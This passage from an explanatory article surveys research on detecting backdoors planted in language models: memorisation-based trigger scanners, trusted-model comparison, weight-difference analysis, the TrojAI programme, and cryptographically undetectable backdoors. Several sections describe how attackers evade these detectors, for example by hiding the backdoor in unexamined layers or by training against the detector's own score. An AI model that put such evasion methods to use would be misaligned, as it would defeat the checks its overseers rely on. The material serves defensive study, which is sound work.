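Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of the search for a trigger by using the fact that language models tend to memorise training text. Their scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then generates a user message and a reply, which often resemble its fine-tuning examples. In 12 poisoned copies of one model, the generated texts matched poisoned examples more closely and more often than they matched clean examples.

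The scanner collects 510 such texts using different sampling settings and picks out the strings that recur in them. It places each candidate string x before a few ordinary questions p and calculates

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div]

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A low value suggests that x is a trigger, for three reasons:

- L_attn is the average attention that the question's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. In the poisoned models, trigger tokens attended mostly to one another and the question's tokens largely ignored them.
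- L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of how undecided the model is about the next token. With ten equally likely tokens the entropy is 2.3, but if one token has a probability of 99% it is close to zero. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence makes the model very certain.
- L_div is low when the model's normal answer becomes improbable once the candidate is present.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough. The table shows how many poisoned models the scanner flagged.

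| Backdoor | Model | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from a public website | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
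| Insecure code | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 is too few to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time, and it would raise hundreds of false alarms on a website with thousands of models.

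Loose triggers helped the scanner in some cases. The strings it recovered from the Llama models with the fixed-sentence backdoor were on average only 65% similar to the real trigger, but most still activated the backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, a string that looked nothing like the trigger more than doubled the rate of insecure code. But a loose trigger was not essential, since the scanner caught every poisoned copy of Phi-4-mini, the model that responded least to fragments.

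Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the attacker's output. This is true of the search, but the last step uses one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that slightly changed a model's political advice, for example, would need a different test. All the backdoors in the study came from supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model would reveal a few hundred documents from its pretraining data.

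The attention signal may also be less general than it looks. It was clearest when the trigger made the question irrelevant, and weaker when the model still had to write code that fitted the request. It could be weaker still in a Gaperon model, which has to read the English text to continue it in French, and whose trigger uses many of the heads that normally handle language.

### One sample in 512

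Haselhorst and colleagues tested the assumption about memorisation on their Harry Potter backdoor, which has no fixed phrase to memorise. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of one of the books, which would not have activated the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and did not run the rest of the scanner, so this was a weaker test than running the full method. The result still suggests that counting recurring strings won't work well when each poisoned example expresses the trigger differently.

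Their own method compares the suspicious model with a trusted one. They fine-tune the trusted model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal values match those of the suspicious model as closely as possible. Then they score a new prompt x by how much the two still differ:

s(x) = Σ ‖h_trusted(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h is the list of internal values at one layer and the sum covers all layers. The trusted model has learned the suspicious model's ordinary behaviour but has seen no examples of the backdoor, so the score should be high near the trigger.

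The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average on a related measure, even though they didn't set off the backdoor. When the researchers scored the 512 texts from the memorisation test, the question about the book title ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A defender could therefore use the scores to decide which subjects to investigate.

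An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its internal values close to those of the trusted one. In the Harry Potter test, this lowered the scores but also reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48% or less. Haselhorst's team tried this with only one backdoor. The method is also little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related subjects for a defender to come across. In addition, a few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to the triggers.

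### Reading the trigger from the weights

The methods described so far all run the suspect model. Khilar instead looked for the trigger by comparing the model's weights with those from before fine-tuning. If ΔW is the change in one of the weight matrices and x_k is the usual input to that layer for token k, then ‖ΔW x_k‖ measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. This value should be high for a token that became a trigger during fine-tuning.

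The raw values are almost useless, because fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens regardless of the training data. Rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean models and calculated how many standard deviations the suspicious model's value for each token was above their average. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, one of which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the highest-ranked word was part of the trigger.

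Khilar then tried to defeat the method. One attack planted the backdoor in layers above those the method examines and filled the lower ones with random changes of a normal size. The method found none of the triggers in eight such models, and the backdoors still worked every time. Another attack added the method's own score to the training error to keep that score low. This also reduced recovery to zero without weakening the backdoor or lowering accuracy on clean inputs, though in only two backdoor designs.

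The method also needs the original model, and Khilar tested it only on models with at most about 500 million parameters. Finding the trigger in the weights doesn't make it easy to remove. In one test, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after all the examined weights were restored to their original values.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest set of detection tests comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Analysing the weights was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had similar models for comparison. Searching for the trigger took much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger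 models.

Detectors for images often failed on language, and many were very sensitive to how the evaluators had trained the models. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. Reese and colleagues also consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, since a defender can't be sure that none of it remains.

For large language models, they call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". In one of the programme's rounds with language models, the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned and clean models perfectly, but every trigger in those poisoned models worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models,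 less reliable triggers had made little difference.

Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only a weak backdoor, like the one triggered by a rare string in Hu and colleagues' command-line agents. A detector that looks for a reliable change in behaviour could easily miss such a backdoor. TrojAI also left out AI agents and any model with more than about seven billion parameters.

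### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their first construction works with any classifier h that answers yes or no. The attacker reads part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and builds

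f*(x) = the opposite of h(x) if the signature is valid, and h(x) otherwise

Anyone with the secret signing key can hide a valid signature in tiny changes to almost any input and reverse the model's answer. Other people can query the backdoored model f* as often as they like, but to find an input on which it differs from the original model h, they would have to forge a signature. This protects the backdoor only from people who can't look inside the model, since an inspector might notice the part that checks signatures.

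The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, for which no efficient method is known. Goldwasser's team give a similar result for another type of random network, based on a different hard problem.

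These networks are far simpler than a modern language model. Khilar cites later work that extends undetectable backdoors to pretrained image networks, and a result for certain deep networks that holds even against a defender with unlimited computing power. The attacker constructs the weights in all of these cases, whereas the 2017 attacker could only add training examples. Kaneko's theorem suggests that triggers planted through training examples can't be hidden as thoroughly from a defender who has enough labelled examples.

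Christiano and colleagues also show when defence is possible. In their game, the defender receives the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to VC × ε, where VC is the measure of flexibility from Manoj and Blum's theorem and ε is the share of answers the attacker may change. With a VC of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the product is 0.001, and the defender is almost always right. For large neural networks, VC is so high that this guarantee is of little use. If the defender's computing power is limited, the attacker can also scramble a sufficiently complex program so that the defender can't find the trigger efficiently, provided that certain cryptographic tools exist.

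### Planted or natural?

Even a defender who finds a trigger may not know whether somebody planted it. Khaddaj and colleagues used their photos of cats in hats to argue that a detector must rely on assumptions to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Detection by spectral signatures relies on the assumption that poisoned examples produce distinct internal values, and Neural Cleanse relies on the assumption that natural shortcuts are larger than planted ones.

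Khaddaj's team instead assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. In the office-door example, an extra photo of someone in purple glasses filed under the director's name could noticeably strengthen the link between the glasses and the director, while one more photo of an employee with brown hair would change very little. The detector they built on this assumption has mathematical guarantees, but these don't cover cases where the attacker chooses a weaker trigger or where a natural feature in the data is stronger than the trigger.

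The same problem caused false alarms in TrojAI, where detectors flagged clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts. Reese and colleagues report that statistical methods and tests with image patches reduced these errors, but they still list how to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones as a question for future research.
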